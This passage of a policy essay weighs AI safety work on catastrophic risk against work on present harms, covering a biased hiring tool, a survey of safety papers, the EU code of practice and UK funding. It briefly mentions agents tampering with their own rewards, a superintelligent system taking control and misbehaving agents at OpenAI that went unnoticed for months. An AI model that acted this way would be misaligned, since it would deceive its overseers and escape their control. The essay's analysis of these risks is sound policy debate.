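The same failure can cause harm without a rogue agent. Suppose an employer trains a hiring tool to choose people who resemble those it has promoted. If the employer rarely promoted women who had taken parental leave, the tool gets a high score for rejecting them. In both cases, the developers rewarded something that was easy to measure and got behaviour they should not have wanted. Research on better ways of scoring behaviour would help with both.

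This is a good argument for working on shared problems, but it has two limits. First, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones can create a false sense of security. For example, blocking internet access during training does nothing to control an agent that needs the internet to do its job. Second, some present harms are not failures of control. If a hiring tool perfectly obeys a prejudiced employer, its victims need a discrimination law, and research on loss of control would not help them.

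Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation and the erosion of trust, until society can no longer cope with a shock. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), also argues that existing systems belong in the discussion of existential risk. If existing systems can contribute to catastrophe, some work on present harms is also work on catastrophic risk. But the idea is hard to test, and it could be used to call almost any social problem an existential risk.

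### Proposals to merge the fields

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety was never mainly about extinction. They warn that presenting it that way may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

To find out what AI safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383, then sorted the risks these discussed into eight types. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify an image, for example. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own rewards, and included the few papers directly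 about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and should welcome a wide range of motives and methods.

The breadth they found results partly from how they searched. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in research on noisy data. They acknowledge that they also left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Their search ended in November 2023, long before the incidents at OpenAI. A count of papers also shows what researchers have worked on, which may not be what they should work on next.

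Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's practical suggestion is still sensible. Aviation engineers can share a system for reporting faults without agreeing on the most likely cause of the next crash. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also say they do not want to diminish concern about existential risk. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that works mainly on present harms, takes a similar position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus.

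### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both agendas. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

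Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list, but the final version does not. People who fear that attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms can cite this change, although other EU laws also address discrimination.

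The two agendas fit together best in the rules on serious incidents. The AI Act's definition covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so the same reporting system serves both. Under the code, companies have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the type of harm.

This would have helped less with OpenAI's incidents than it seems. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident, and OpenAI learned of some of them months later. It is also doubtful whether the rules cover an internal model that never reaches the market. Many cases of misbehaviour would not count as serious incidents. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has admitted that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a security incident. A duty to monitor agents would do more to fill this gap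 than a shorter deadline.

### Does one agenda take money from the other?

The most common complaint about the focus on catastrophic risk is that it diverts limited attention and money to a speculative danger and away from people whom AI is harming now. Dignum similarly says that investment in AI generally uses money that could have gone elsewhere.

The usual reply is that the budget isn't fixed, because a new concern can bring in new money. Some critics also suspected that the extinction statement was an industry ploy. Two people who had helped collect the signatures replied in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

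Britain funds both kinds of research. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Responsible AI UK together received about £65 million. In 2024 the government's agency for high-risk research, ARIA, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees for powerful AI systems. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, followed in July 2025 with the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million.

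The newer programmes did not cancel the older grants, which counts against a simple version of the complaint. They may help some of the same researchers, since the Verifiability Node, too, worked on mathematical guarantees. UKRI, which funds Responsible AI UK, is also a partner in the Alignment Project.

When the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government explicitly put one agenda ahead of the other inside a public body, and critics are right to count this as evidence that the two compete for attention.

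The Alignment Project also takes money from companies, including Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI. Dignum's objection to Anthropic's part in the encyclical would apply here too, because the companies that build the models help pay for research on the models' risks, while the people who might be harmed have no comparable role. The fund could partly answer this objection by supporting work on detecting misbehaving agents sooner, and by asking organisations such as the Australian agency that runs Medicare what they would have needed to know in June.
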